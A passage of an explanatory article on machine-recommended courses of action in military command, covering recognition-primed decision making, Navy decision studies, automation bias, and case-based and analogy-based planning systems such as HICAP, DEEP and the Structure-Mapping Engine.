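# Machine-recommended courses of action in military command: reasoning from past cases and how far commanders rely on it

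## How commanders choose a course of action and where a machine recommendation enters

A military decision-support system (DSS) is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Many only organise information or do calculations, but some recommend a course of action (COA), a plan stating which forces do what, where, when and to what end. One long-standing method is to search records for an earlier operation that resembles the present situation and adapt what commanders did then. Newer systems use language models, search and simulation. The effect of a recommendation depends on how good it is and on what the commander does with it.

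A staff might have one hour to propose how to get several hundred civilians out of a threatened city. The standard procedure is to gather everyone at the embassy and leave from there, but in this example nobody knows whether the roads to the embassy are safe. *HICAP* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues, 1999) describes a planning program built for this kind of operation. When an officer selects the task of choosing assembly areas, the program lists stored ways of doing it and a set of questions, including whether there are hostile forces between the embassy and the evacuees. The officer answers "uncertain", and the closest match is now a plan that begins by sending a drone to look. If the drone finds gunmen, the officer answers one more question, about the gunmen, and the program brings up Operation Eastern Exit, the 1991 American evacuation of Mogadishu, in which an escorted transport collected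 evacuees scattered across the city and took them to the embassy. If the officer accepts, the program adds two tasks to the plan: assigning an escort strong enough to deter an attack, and bringing the evacuees in under its protection.

The staff now has a plan that worked once, in Mogadishu. Somebody still has to judge whether this city is enough like Mogadishu.

### The planning steps

The commander is the officer who has authority over the force and answers for the decision. The staff are the officers who collect information for the commander, write plans and check them. They start from doctrine, the armed forces' published guidance on how to conduct a given type of operation. Doctrine can be detailed (Muñoz-Avila and colleagues encoded more than 200 tasks for evacuations alone) and still leave a good deal open, so the commander strikes out tasks that do not apply, adds others and fills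 the gaps from experience. The names and number of the steps vary between armed forces, but the usual sequence runs like this:

1. Understand the mission: what higher authority wants, what forces and time there are, what the enemy might do.
2. Develop COAs, usually several.
3. Compare them with one another and against the conditions they would have to survive.
4. Decide. The commander picks one, alters it, or sends the staff back to work.

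Software can enter at any of these steps. At the first, it can select which reports and contacts reach the staff and in what order. At the second, it can propose COAs, as the evacuation planner does. At the third, it can rank them. *Domain-specific criteria to direct and evaluate planning systems* collects logistical factors for judging which of several evacuation COAs a force could supply, with the aim of automating the comparison. Software can also criticise COAs. *Leveraging Historical Experience to Evaluate and Adapt Courses of Action* introduces MICCA, a tool that helps planners evaluate and adapt historical plans, including when no single plan is sufficient.

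Eastern Exit shows how a program could help by criticizing a plan, even though this seems the most modest of these jobs. Doctrine requires someone to inspect evacuees before they board military transport. In Mogadishu, nobody assigned that task to a ground team, and one evacuee produced a weapon during a helicopter flight. A program that only listed unassigned tasks could have caught the omission.

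Where the machine enters the process also affects how easily a commander can disagree with it. A commander who sees a proposed plan knows there is something to accept or refuse, but one who reads reports filtered by software may not know that anything is missing.

### Recognition-primed decision making

The four steps assume that people decide by comparing options. A full comparison is laborious, because the person must list the options, choose the dimensions on which to judge them, weight each dimension, rate every option on every dimension, and add up the results to find the winner. The psychologist Gary Klein studied commanders of urban fire crews and found that they seldom did anything like this. His chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, describes his account, recognition-primed decision making. In this account, an experienced person recognises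 a situation as typical, which brings a typical response to mind, and acts on the first response that looks workable.

In one of his cases, a commander arrives at a four-storey apartment building and sees, through a basement window, a fire in the laundry chute. There is no smoke at the front, so he takes it for a new fire climbing a vertical shaft. Recognising this gives him a goal (put it out before it spreads), cues to watch (how far up the shaft it has got), an expectation (his crews can get above it in time) and an action (send hoses to the first and second floors). The crews report that the fire has already passed them, and back at the front he sees smoke coming from under the eaves. His expectation has failed, so he drops his first reading. The new reading gives him a new goal and new actions, and he switches from fighting the fire to searching for residents and calls a second alarm.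 He never weighs search-and-rescue against firefighting on a list of criteria.

The model has three versions of increasing difficulty. In the simplest, the person recognises the situation and does the obvious thing. In the second, they imagine carrying out the action, look for what might go wrong, and modify the plan or move on to the next most typical one. In the third, the situation is unfamiliar or violates expectations, and they have to gather information and reassess before they can think of an action. In both harder versions, the person evaluates one option at a time, asking whether it will work rather than whether it is the best.

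In one study, urban fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience used recognition at 80% of 156 decision points, but that count included trivial decisions. A second study counted only non-routine command decisions, and the share was 58% for experts and 46% for novices. Tank platoon leaders, the only soldiers in the tabulation, used recognition in 42% of decisions, but they were cadets in their first ten days of training. Comparing options was therefore not rare in hard decisions, although the coding favored that result by classing a decision as "analytical" if there was any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly.

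According to Klein and colleagues, recognition suits experienced people, short deadlines and changing conditions. People tend to compare options instead when the data are abstract, when the problem has many interacting parts, when parties disagree, or when somebody will have to justify the choice afterwards. Working out the worst thing an enemy might do also calls for a deliberate search, because recognition can produce tunnel vision there. A staff planning an evacuation in an hour has a short deadline but also faces most of the conditions that favor comparison, so it may not decide as a fire commander does.

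### What the Navy studies found

The best-known military figures come from *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993). The study interviewed 31 experienced people from Aegis cruisers, American warships with a highly automated air-defence system, about real incidents from the fleet. Fourteen incidents yielded 183 decisions, of which 103 were assessments of the situation and 80 were choices of action. The officers chose 95% of their actions by recognition and compared several options for the other 5%, or about four of the 80.

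Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) report in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that officers made about 87% of the assessments by feature matching, recognising that the present situation was like earlier ones. The officers made the other 13% by story generation, building a causal account to make sense of facts that were incomplete or seemed to conflict. Of the 80 actions, the officers meant only 20 to settle the incident. The others served to get more information (14), manage resources (22) or put the ship in a better position (24).

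A "course of action" in this study is a ship's response to an aircraft or vessel, such as issuing a warning or changing course. The 95% figure is therefore no evidence that commanders choose a staff's plan for an operation without comparing alternatives. The interviews were also limited to what people remembered of their own thinking. Klein concedes that in his fire studies he could not rule out that commanders were comparing options unconsciously, though he puts the burden of proof on those who say they were.

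Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, cite the same study with slightly different splits, 87% to 12% for assessments and 94% to 6% for actions. They describe the 94% as recognition of tactics based on the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how a unit may use force. If that is right, a good part of this "recognition" meant matching the contact to a prepared response, which is a narrower skill than Klein's fire commanders showed and much easier to put into software.

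The Navy research programme TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress) took up these findings. The Navy began it after two disasters. The commander of the USS *Stark* held fire on an aircraft that then attacked his ship, and the commander of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The 87% comes from the interviews, not from the laboratory work that the programme's papers report alongside it. The baseline tests recorded how experienced officers performed with the displays they already had.

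In those tests six pairs of officers, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, worked through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 contacts of interest in each. The researchers counted errors that might have caused deaths or serious political embarrassment. The mean was 14, with a range from nine to 22. On average, the officers took half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Morrison and colleagues report that the teams' communications showed mostly feature matching, which agrees with the interviews, but they give no percentage. They also report that judgment went wrong when officers held on to their first assessment of a contact regardless of new information, or judged it by similar contacts and by their own past experience.

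The officers relied on matching and made many serious errors. The tests had no group that decided by formal comparison, so they cannot show that matching caused the errors, and Hutchins and colleagues attributed most of them to overloaded attention and memory. Still, the fact that experts often use a method is poor evidence that it is accurate.

### From the expert's match to the machine's

Earlier decision aids had mostly tried to calculate the best option, but an officer with minutes to act could not use that kind of help. The team aboard the *Vincennes* had three minutes and 40 seconds. For TADMUS, Hutchins and colleagues therefore proposed tools that process information the way experts do, on the hypothesis that officers would then make fewer errors. The tools were to concentrate on assessing the situation, since the action usually followed from the assessment. Officers who assess a situation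 by matching its features need those features to be accurate. Aboard the *Vincennes*, five people at separate displays reported the airliner as descending when the ship's own data tapes recorded it climbing. The programme's prototype accordingly displayed each contact's history and left the decision with the officers.

The evacuation planner goes a step beyond this because it retrieves a course of action. Its designers arrived at this approach differently, through doctrine, case studies and talks with planning experts. They concluded that commanders would reject any tool that did not follow doctrine, leave them in control and give access to pieces of earlier plans. The planner uses case-based reasoning (CBR), which solves a new problem by retrieving a similar stored case and adapting its solution. CBR resembles what Klein's commanders do, but less closely than it appears to.

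Experts do not appear to retrieve individual cases. Klein and colleagues expected fire commanders to recall particular earlier fires and asked about them, but the commanders could rarely name one. Each incident had too many peculiarities for a single precedent to fit all of it, though one sometimes helped with a part. Long experience had merged the individual fires into a sense of what is typical. The evacuation planner, by contrast, retrieves individual episodes, so its plan includes the peculiarities of Mogadishu.

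The fire commander's recognition included an expectation, so when smoke appeared under the eaves he knew that he had misread the fire. The planner's similarity score, by contrast, reflects how far the officer's answers agree with those stored in a case. If the stored questions do not cover the condition of the only bridge, the score will not change when that bridge is down. A high score also does not mean that anyone has worked through the plan in this city to see where it fails. An expert may also skip that check when time is short, but can usually tell an easy recognition from a doubtful one.

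Hutchins and colleagues argued that designers of the automated aids of the 1990s could not anticipate every contingency, so the expert's intuition remained indispensable. Part of that concern still applies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that current AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that data about combat are scarce.

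### Relying on the advice

Reliance is the extent to which a person's final decision follows the system's advice. It can go wrong in either direction.

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, a staff might send a lightly armed escort because the Mogadishu plan had one, although the gunmen in this city have heavier weapons. In an error of omission, the person misses something, such as the broken bridge, because the system did not flag it. One bad outcome does not prove automation bias, since following even a very reliable system will sometimes end badly.

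Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that is more reliable than the alternative, which is often the person's own judgment. A commander who rejects a poor system's advice, or who rejects advice because they know something the system has no record of, is therefore not showing algorithm aversion.

Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. The rate at which people accept advice does not measure it. Suppose a system makes ten recommendations and eight are sound. An officer who accepts those eight and rejects the other two is right all ten times. An officer who accepts eight at random will be right 6.8 times on average, which is worse than accepting all ten and being right eight times.

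## Finding a similar past case and adapting its plan

Whether an officer should follow a recommendation depends partly on how the system arrived at it. If the system works from past cases, the officer would want to know which case it picked, why that case scored highest, and how much of the old plan remains in the new one.

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, gave the method its standard description as a cycle of four steps:

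1. Retrieve. A description of the present situation goes in. The system compares it with the case base, and one or more similar cases come out, usually ranked.
2. Reuse. The retrieved case and the present situation go in, and a proposed plan comes out. It may be the old plan unchanged or a modified version.
3. Revise. The proposed plan goes in and has to pass a test: an expert reads it, a simulator runs it, or a force carries it out. A corrected plan comes out, with a note of what failed.
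4. Retain. The situation, the corrected plan and its result go into the case base, ready for the next search.

If a plan fails, the system should also store the reason, so that later users can avoid the mistake.

The cycle suits military planning less well than it suits a computer help desk, where a technician soon learns whether a repair worked. A staff usually finds out whether its plan works by carrying it out, once, against an enemy who might have acted differently. Designers of military systems have therefore put a simulator into the revise step or left the checking to officers.

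### What a military case contains

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Distributed Episodic Exploratory Planning (DEEP)* (2012) is the final report on a planner the laboratory developed between 2006 and 2011. A case in DEEP has three parts: the plan (what the commander intended), the event (what went wrong or differently than intended) and the outcome. The designers first wanted a fuller record of outcomes, then cut it to a list of goals met and goals failed. An evacuation that got everyone out with heavy troop losses therefore looks the same in the record as one with no losses, unless the goals included avoiding them.

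In DEEP's design, a commander or staff officer enters the objectives, resources, locations and time limits, and the program posts this description in a shared workspace. Several planning programs, each holding the case base of a different commander or group, search their own records and post the plans they find. Other programs adapt and score these plans, and a final one selects the best few for a simulated run, whose results go back into the case base. The laboratory did little work on spreading the workspace across several headquarters and never built its own simulation engine, although a Czech university team connected one of its own.

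A battlefield advisor that the company Cognitive Systems demonstrated in the late 1980s uses a simpler format, which Riesbeck describes in *Knowledge Acquisition for Case-Based Reasoning Systems*. The user fills in an on-screen form with an intelligence estimate, and the program retrieves similar battles as completed forms. Those forms have extra fields for the actions taken and the results, and an expert can add an analysis of why things happened as they did. The advisor does not adapt anything, so the user decides what to do. The battles came from an existing database, the Quantified Judgment Model collection. Goodman's Battle Planner of 1989 also drew on a database of historical battles and is probably the same program or a direct successor.

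Voskoglou and Salem (2014), in *Analogy-Based and Case-Based Reasoning*, point out that a case typically records the problem and the solution or outcome but leaves the expert's reasoning implicit. This makes the plan hard to adapt. For example, a record may show that a commander left a company of soldiers at a bridge. If it does not show whether they were guarding a line of retreat or resting, the next staff cannot tell whether it is safe to use those soldiers elsewhere.

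### Where the cases come from

The DEEP team first looked for cases in history, the obvious source. They encoded real operations, from Second World War engagements to recent humanitarian missions, but few had enough recorded data to make a usable case. A handful of cases is also too few to test a retrieval method, because choosing the best one is too easy. The team did not want to write more by hand, since that would have been slow and might have biased the system towards its authors' examples.

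The team turned to two larger collections. One came from JAGUAR, an American programme for planning air operations, whose software trials had left records of thousands of missions. The other came from StarCraft, a science-fiction strategy game whose players publish replays of their matches. Each replay became a case, with features such as the map, the winner, and the units each player had built at every interval of 2,000 game frames. This gave the team thousands of cases with known winners, and they could also test a modified plan by running it in the game. But the cases show only how to win StarCraft, and the Air Force Research Laboratory treated them as material for research on the method.

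Rowe and Knight (2019), in *Case-Based Reasoning for Summarizing Simulation Results*, generated their cases by simulation. Exercises would be more realistic, but Rowe and Knight note that data from exercises and actual conflict are expensive and scarce, and that realistic wargames with human players take a lot of time and money. Their model of a missile exchange between two fleets has 26 parameters, including the number of ships on each side, how many hits a ship survives, and how many missiles it fires in a salvo. They drew 100,000 random combinations of values, ran each through the model, and recorded how long the fight lasted and how the losses compared. The cases contain nothing about aircraft, readiness, the distance between the fleets or the requirements of the mission, because the model left these out.

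Cases can also be written from a rule. Park, Hong and Kim (2011), in *Realtime Strategy Generation System using Case-based Reasoning*, built a Korean program that proposes tactics for simulated infantry squads. They produced its first 250 cases in a spreadsheet, with 25 to 45 soldiers, rifles for 50% to 70% of them, and smaller shares of machine guns and mortars. The "solution" in each case is the order in which to use the weapons, which the designers computed from the ratios between the two sides. Nobody had fought these battles, even in a simulator, so a search of the cases can only return approximately what the designers' rule would give.

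### How a program scores similarity

The retrieve step needs a similarity measure. A common one compares the two situations feature by feature, gives each feature a similarity between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average:

S = Σ(w_i × s_i) / Σ w_i

Here s_i is the similarity on feature i and w_i is the weight of that feature. Suppose a staff is planning an attack and the case base holds two candidates, with these invented figures:

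| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Force ratio | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Terrain | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Enemy posture | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Time available | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.725 | 0.70 |
| Score with posture counted double | 0.62 | 0.76 |

With equal weights, case A scores 2.9 / 4 = 0.725 and case B scores 2.8 / 4 = 0.70, so the staff sees the plan from case A. Doubling the weight of enemy posture adds 0.2 to A's total and 1.0 to B's, and both totals are now divided by five. Case B then leads by 0.76 to 0.62, so the staff sees a different plan even though the battlefield has not changed. The order flips as soon as posture is weighted more than 12.5% above each of the other features. The recommended plan thus depends on who set the weights, and an officer who sees only the winning case cannot tell how close the result was.

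An average also lets good matches make up for a bad one. If case A closely matches the present situation except that the enemy was retreating then and has dug in now, the matching terrain does not make the old plan any safer. One remedy is to require a case to match on some features before its score counts.

Somebody also has to specify how similar the values of each feature are. In the battlefield advisor, an expert does this by arranging the possible values of each field in a tree. Prepared and fortified defences might sit together under "strong defences", with hasty defences on a separate branch, so that a prepared defence matches a fortified one better than a hasty one. The expert can also define new fields from existing ones. The standard example is the ratio of attackers to defenders, which is more informative about a battle than the size of either army.

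Riesbeck reports that experts had trouble judging how much weight to give each field, and that their rankings were a less robust guide to similarity than the trees and the derived fields. The program could set initial weights itself, based on which past cases had similar results, and he advised leaving those weights alone except in special circumstances.

Park and colleagues let the decision-maker set the weights. Their program calculates a distance, so a lower number means a closer match, but the weights work the same way. The user enters a weight for each attribute, based on how important he considers it or how lethal the weapon is, or accepts the default values. A commander who believes that mortars decide battles will then get precedents that match on mortars. He may take them as independent support for his belief, although his own weights helped select them.

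Rowe and Knight used regression to find which parameters most affected the simulated losses, and the size of the friendly side's missile salvo ranked first. They then sorted the runs into a tree, with the most influential parameter at the top and ten branches at each level. To predict the result of a new situation, they followed the branches that matched it and averaged the results of the runs at the end. The trees had seven levels, so on any one path at most seven of the 26 parameters determined which past runs counted as similar. Oddly, the regression also linked larger defensive salvos to worse results for the side that fired them. Deriving weights from data avoids an expert's guesswork, but someone should still check whether the weights make sense.

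Faster retrieval can require further compromises. DEEP's first retrieval method took almost three minutes to search 1,000 cases. Its replacement took 390 milliseconds because it prepares an index in advance and then counts how many features match exactly. Exact matching treats a prepared defence as no more similar to a fortified defence than to no defence at all, unless somebody adds a finer comparison. The team timed both methods on cases with randomly chosen features, so the test could not show whether either finds useful precedents.

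A past case can closely match the current situation even though its plan would need a lot of change. *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning*, a review of the field, distinguishes retrieval distance, which is how far apart the two situations are, from adaptation distance, which is how far the old solution is from the one needed now. For example, an evacuation from the same port with the same ships may match on nearly every feature, but if its plan relied on a pier that has since collapsed, the staff might do better with an evacuation from another port that used small boats. Some researchers therefore compare how the parts of a situation relate to one another, an approach known as structural mapping.

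The method assumes that similar situations have similar results, which is not always true. When Rowe and Knight compared their predictions with fresh runs of the simulation, the average error was 0.129 on a loss ratio from 0 to 1. The larger errors were spread fairly evenly between 0.10 and 0.75. They suspect that small differences in the starting conditions can lead to very different outcomes. Where that happens, the closest past case may be a battle with the opposite result.

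### An evacuation plan in HICAP

HICAP, the evacuation planner, uses a simpler score and relies more on its user. *Using Guidelines to Constrain Interactive Case-Based HTN Planning* (Muñoz-Avila, McFarlane and colleagues, 1999) explains how HICAP turns doctrine into a finished plan.

The officer starts with a hierarchy of tasks. The top level contains the large steps that doctrine prescribes, such as inserting a forward command element, landing the main body of the force, processing the evacuees and preparing a safe haven. The program displays the chain of command next to the hierarchy, with links showing which part of the force is responsible for each task. The officer can edit the tasks and the links. If a task always breaks down in the same way, the program displays its parts immediately. For tasks that depend on the circumstances, such as choosing assembly areas, the officer opens the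 case base.

The program now lists cases and questions together. Each case is either a standard procedure or a recorded episode. The officer can select a standard procedure, such as the embassy procedure, only after confirming that all its conditions hold, but can select a recorded episode, such as Mogadishu, as a partial match even if some of the officer's answers differ from it or are missing.

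Each answer changes the ranking. The score of a case is

(matches − mismatches) / number of question-and-answer pairs in the case

Suppose an episode has five such pairs, and the officer has answered four of the questions, three the same way as the episode and one differently. The episode scores (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4. A case with only one question, answered the same way, scores 1, so the advice to send a drone can top the list after a single answer. A detailed record of a real operation, by contrast, tends to start with a low score that rises only as the officer answers more questions.

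The formula gives every question equal weight. This avoids arguments over weights, but it is still a choice, and it means that a question about hostile forces on the road has the same effect as one about the number of buses. The program orders the questions by how often they occur in the highest-ranked cases, so a decisive question that belongs to only one case may appear far down the list.

The officer keeps selecting cases until the lowest level of the hierarchy consists of concrete actions, each with a part of the force responsible for it. That hierarchy is the finished plan. If the situation changes, the officer can revise an answer, and the program then ranks the cases again but does not change the plan. An officer who revises an answer but doesn't notice the new ranking will keep a plan built on the old one.

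Adding cases creates maintenance work. HICAP checks whether all of one case's conditions also appear in another's, because one of the two could then keep the other out of search results. If it finds such a pair, it alerts the user, who decides which case to change or delete.

### Testing HICAP in a simulator

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested one decision from such a plan: how to move 64 evacuees from a crossroads outside a city to the embassy. There were four options, trucks or helicopters, each with or without an armed escort. The enemy consisted of two-man teams with rifles and missile launchers, armed with anti-tank missiles in one scenario and anti-aircraft missiles in the other. One researcher ran a military simulator of the kind American forces use in training. Another used HICAP and had to find out through its questions what weapons the enemy had.

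The researchers ran each option ten times in each scenario, 80 runs in all. The average losses were:

| Option | Anti-tank missiles: evacuees | Anti-tank missiles: friendly units | Anti-aircraft missiles: evacuees | Anti-aircraft missiles: friendly units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured trucks | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trucks with tanks | 3.2 | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Helicopters | 56.0 | 7.0 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
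| Helicopters with attack helicopters | 0 | 0.8 | 20.0 | 6.3 |

With HICAP, the researcher chose escorted helicopters against the anti-tank missiles and escorted trucks against the anti-aircraft missiles. No evacuees died in either scenario, and both choices destroyed more enemy teams than any alternative. The study compared these results with three simple strategies. Choosing at random would have saved about 48 evacuees on average in the first scenario and 43 in the second. Always sending an escort but picking the vehicle at random would have saved about 62 in the first and 54 in the second. Escorted trucks, the most common choice in real evacuations of the previous decade, would have saved about 61 in the first and all 64 in the second.

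So HICAP led its user to the best option in both scenarios, but the user made only one choice in each. The 80 runs measured how good the four options were. In the second scenario, the user's choice matched the usual practice. In the first, the advantage in evacuees saved was small. An average loss of 3.2 with the reported spread of 10.1 is possible only if nine of the ten runs lost nobody and one lost 32 people. The gain in friendly units was clearer, with 0.8 lost instead of 7.4.

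The three rival strategies also ignored the enemy's weapons, while HICAP's user learned about them during the questions. An officer who knew that the enemy had anti-aircraft missiles might well choose trucks without the software's help. The test would have been more informative if it had included a group of officers with the same information but no case base. It supports the useful idea that planners choose better when prompted to find out about the enemy than when they follow habit, but it doesn't show that precedents help. The user was a researcher, and the simulated task was a small part of a real evacuation.

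A historical case base usually holds only one trip for each set of circumstances, so the staff cannot tell whether its outcome was typical. If the escorted trucks had made this trip only once, the record would have shown a complete success nine times out of ten and a disaster the tenth.

### Adapting the old plan

HICAP leaves most adaptation to the officer, who edits the tasks and chooses among cases for each part of the plan. Other systems automate more of the adaptation.

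The simplest way to adapt an old plan is substitution, which keeps the plan's structure and replaces the parts that do not fit. This works well for selecting forces. ForMAT, an American decision aid of the early 1990s, used case-based reasoning to make knowledge about military forces available to planners of large operations. A planner who finds the force list from an earlier deployment can keep its general shape and swap in units that are available now. But one replacement often requires another. A different aircraft may need different fuel, different mechanics and a longer runway, and a program that exchanges only the aircraft would then list forces that cannot operate.

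The Korean squad program changes the order of the old plan's actions as well as their details. In its demonstration, the closest past case used the mortars last. The program compared the strength of each weapon on the two sides in the past and current cases, then moved the mortars earlier in the sequence, after the machine guns and before the rifles and grenades. The movement orders changed to match. Instead of pulling back at the end to fire its mortars, the squad could prepare them first and then close in. The design calls for storing a plan according to whether it succeeded, but the final screen lets the user save the adapted plan at once, so an untested plan can become a precedent for the next one.

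Sometimes no single case is enough, and developers of a case-based aid for defending ships against torpedoes had to build new cases from parts of old ones. When plans are purely numerical, arithmetic can combine the cases. Rowe and Knight take a new situation with 50, 50 and 80 weapons of three types and two stored cases, one with 100, 50 and 0 and the other with 0, 30 and 100. About half of the first case plus four-fifths of the second comes very close to the required numbers. Predicting the result is harder. They calculate it from the same two weights and give 0.733, but the sum they print comes to 0.884, which is better than the result of either original battle. In 2,000 trials, combining two cases worked well only when the cases were fairly similar. For similar cases, the average error was 0.103, slightly lower than the tree's, but the errors varied so much that Rowe and Knight usually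 preferred the tree.

Plans made of actions are harder to merge, since two sensible actions may interfere with each other. To handle this, the DEEP team recorded which actions and goals support each other and which conflict. An action supports another if it brings about something the other needs. Two actions conflict if they compete for the same resources. Each link has a weight, and the program looks for the set of actions that satisfies links with the greatest total weight. It satisfies a supporting link by accepting both ends or rejecting both, and a conflict link by accepting one end and rejecting the other.

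Suppose one past case suggests flying evacuees out by helicopter, another suggests using the helicopters to watch the coast road, and the goal is to have everyone out by dusk. The flights support that goal with a weight of 3, the patrol supports it with a weight of 1, and the conflict over the helicopters has a weight of 2. With the goal fixed, accepting both actions gives a total of 3 + 1 = 4, accepting only the patrol gives 1 + 2 = 3, and accepting only the flights gives 3 + 2 = 5, so the program keeps the flights. If an action needs something that is missing on the ground and that no other action can provide, the program starts by rejecting it and strengthens its links, so that the rejection is more likely to affect the rest of the plan.

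A weakness of the method is its assumption that every action in a past case supported the goals that the operation met and worked against the goals it failed to meet. A commander may succeed despite a bad decision, and the program would then treat that decision as having contributed to the success.

MICCA, the tool for evaluating and adapting historical plans, was to take over at this point. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes a set of specialised programs, called critics, that estimate how easily a retrieved plan could break down, what it would cost, what threats it faces, whether it violates any policy and how much change it needs. Another program compares the plans in pairs, taking the criteria in order of importance. If risk comes first, a slightly safer plan ranks above a much cheaper one, and cost matters only when the risks are equal. Whoever chooses that order strongly influences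 the recommendation, as does whoever sets the weights in a similarity score. Further programs then take turns repairing parts of the plan, such as its timing or use of resources, while a coordinator decides which one works next. The officer reviews the plans that remain.

Adapting a past plan requires a suitable plan to start from. The designers of MICCA assumed that the case base would "always" offer a good starting point, and deliberately did not address when heavy adaptation becomes planning from scratch. By 2013, MICCA did combine case-based reasoning with generative planning, in which a program builds a plan from actions and their effects. HICAP could use its cases to suggest an escorted helicopter flight but not to calculate whether the helicopters would need to refuel in the air, so its developers began connecting it to a planner that handles numbers. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also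 mention an earlier system that used the reasons behind past planning decisions, which most cases do not record, to suggest plan changes to the user.

A plan may also need changing after the operation has started. DEEP's designers wanted the program to feed partial results back into the workspace so that it could adapt the plan again. They had no reliable way to decide how far events must depart from the plan before a new one is worth the disruption. Commanders had relied on intuition to decide this, and the laboratory made the problem the subject of its next project.

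### How far the systems got

Aamodt and Plaza reported in 1994 that some case-based applications were already in daily use, but the published accounts of the military planning programs describe demonstrations, limited tests and intentions. HICAP was tested in a simulator experiment, and its developers expected it to become part of a Navy system for planning evacuations and monitoring them as they unfolded. ForMAT existed by 1994, but its developers were still planning how to evaluate it with users. The battlefield advisor was a demonstration with funding from DARPA, the American defence research agency. The Korean program generated tactics for computer-controlled soldiers. Park and colleagues showed it working through an example but did not measure whether its tactics won.

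Rowe and Knight tested how well their case base predicted the results of the simulation that had produced it, so their test does not show how well the case base or the simulation would predict a battle. They planned to use a model with about 300 parameters next.

DEEP was the most ambitious of the group. The laboratory scaled it back in 2009 after concluding that it had underestimated the research needed, and most of MICCA was still in development when the final report appeared. That report gives search times but no figures for the quality of the plans. The team tried to have the program learn which StarCraft plans to select, but this work stalled because they could not find a meaningful way to score the plans during play. DEEP remained a research prototype at the laboratory's site in Rome, New York, and its developers never made it robust enough to give to other research groups.

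## Matching relations between units, terrain and aims

A weighted average of features can rate two battles as nearly identical although only one was an ambush. Forbus, Usher and Chapman (2003) give an example of an ambush in *Qualitative spatial reasoning about sketch maps*. A battalion, Alpha, pursues a small enemy unit that seems to be escaping. The unit is bait, and an enemy division, Berserker, hidden behind a mountain range, attacks Alpha from the rear.

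A feature list for this battle would contain a battalion, a division, a small unit and some mountains. The same list would fit a battle in which the division stood in full view in front of the mountains and Alpha kept its distance. The ambush depended on who could see whom, whether the division could get from its hiding place to Alpha's path, and why the small unit was running away. A designer could add a yes-or-no feature for "ambush", but somebody would have to recognise the ambush before the program could search for others like it. The feature also would not show which unit had hidden where, which a staff needs to know before it can apply the lesson to another map.

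### Gentner's theory of analogy

Structural mapping, which compares situations by relations of this kind, comes from psychology. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) set out to explain how people understand a comparison such as "a battery is like a reservoir". The comparison means that both store energy and release it to power something else. Batteries and reservoirs also both tend to be cylindrical, but this does not strengthen the comparison, so counting shared features does not explain how people understand it.

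In her theory an attribute describes one thing, as in LARGE(x), while a relation connects two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation connects other relations, as when one collision causes another. An analogy pairs the things in a familiar situation, the base, with the things in a new one, the target, under three rules:

1. Discard the attributes.
2. Try to keep the relations. If b₁ and b₂ in the base correspond to t₁ and t₂ in the target, then R(b₁, b₂) suggests R(t₁, t₂).
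3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system, held together by higher-order relations such as cause. Gentner named this the systematicity principle.

The third rule explains why only some relations carry over. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over "more massive" but not "hotter", because mass is connected to attraction and orbit.

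Now take an invented fight in a town. A foot patrol runs after a lone motorcyclist, and six gunmen are waiting behind a block of flats. It shares almost no features with the battle in the mountains, but its relations line up:

| Relation | Mountain battle | Town battle |
|---|---|---|
| X chases Y | Alpha, Bait | patrol, motorcyclist |
| X is hidden from Y | Berserker, Alpha | gunmen, patrol |
| X can reach the path of Y | Berserker, Alpha | gunmen, patrol |

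The pairing is consistent because the gunmen correspond to Berserker in every row. In the mountain battle, these three relations together caused Alpha's surprise. That causal link makes them a system, so under the theory, this battle is a better match for the town than another mountain battle with the same kinds of unit but none of the relations. The link also suggests that the patrol in the town is about to be surprised.

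The suggestion may be wrong, because Berserker was a division and the patrol might beat six gunmen. The first rule discards size because it is an attribute. That does little harm when a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, but the number of enemies matters a great deal to a commander. A designer can restore the information by recording a relation such as "outnumbers", but only if somebody thinks of it. The 1983 theory also requires relations to match identically, so if one officer records "hidden from" and another "not yet seen by", the program needs a way to match phrases that mean nearly the same thing.

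### The Structure-Mapping Engine

The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner described in 1989, implements the theory as a program. According to *Companion Cognitive Systems* (Forbus, Klenk and Hinrichs, 2008), SME takes two structured descriptions, a base and a target, along with optional constraints on what may match what, and returns one or more mappings. Each mapping contains a list of correspondences, a score for the quality of the match, and candidate inferences, which are facts from the base that the target lacks but that would complete the pattern. The score favours higher-order structure and things that take part in systems of relations (*Qualitative Event Perception*, 2024).

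A high score means that two descriptions have a similar structure, but the inferences drawn from the match may still be false. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) lists the checks that remain: the mapping must be consistent, the inferences must not contradict what is already known about the target, and they should be relevant to the user's goal if there is one.

### Locating an ambush on a new map

Forbus, Usher and Chapman put such checks into nuSketch Battlespace, a program in which officers draw a plan as a sketch map. The user states what each mark stands for, along with the units' tasks and the reasons for them, so the program does not have to recognise drawings. It treats a mountain range as an area but a unit as a point, because the size of a unit's symbol does not show how much ground the unit occupies. The program then works out which marks touch, which contain others and which lie to the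 north of others.

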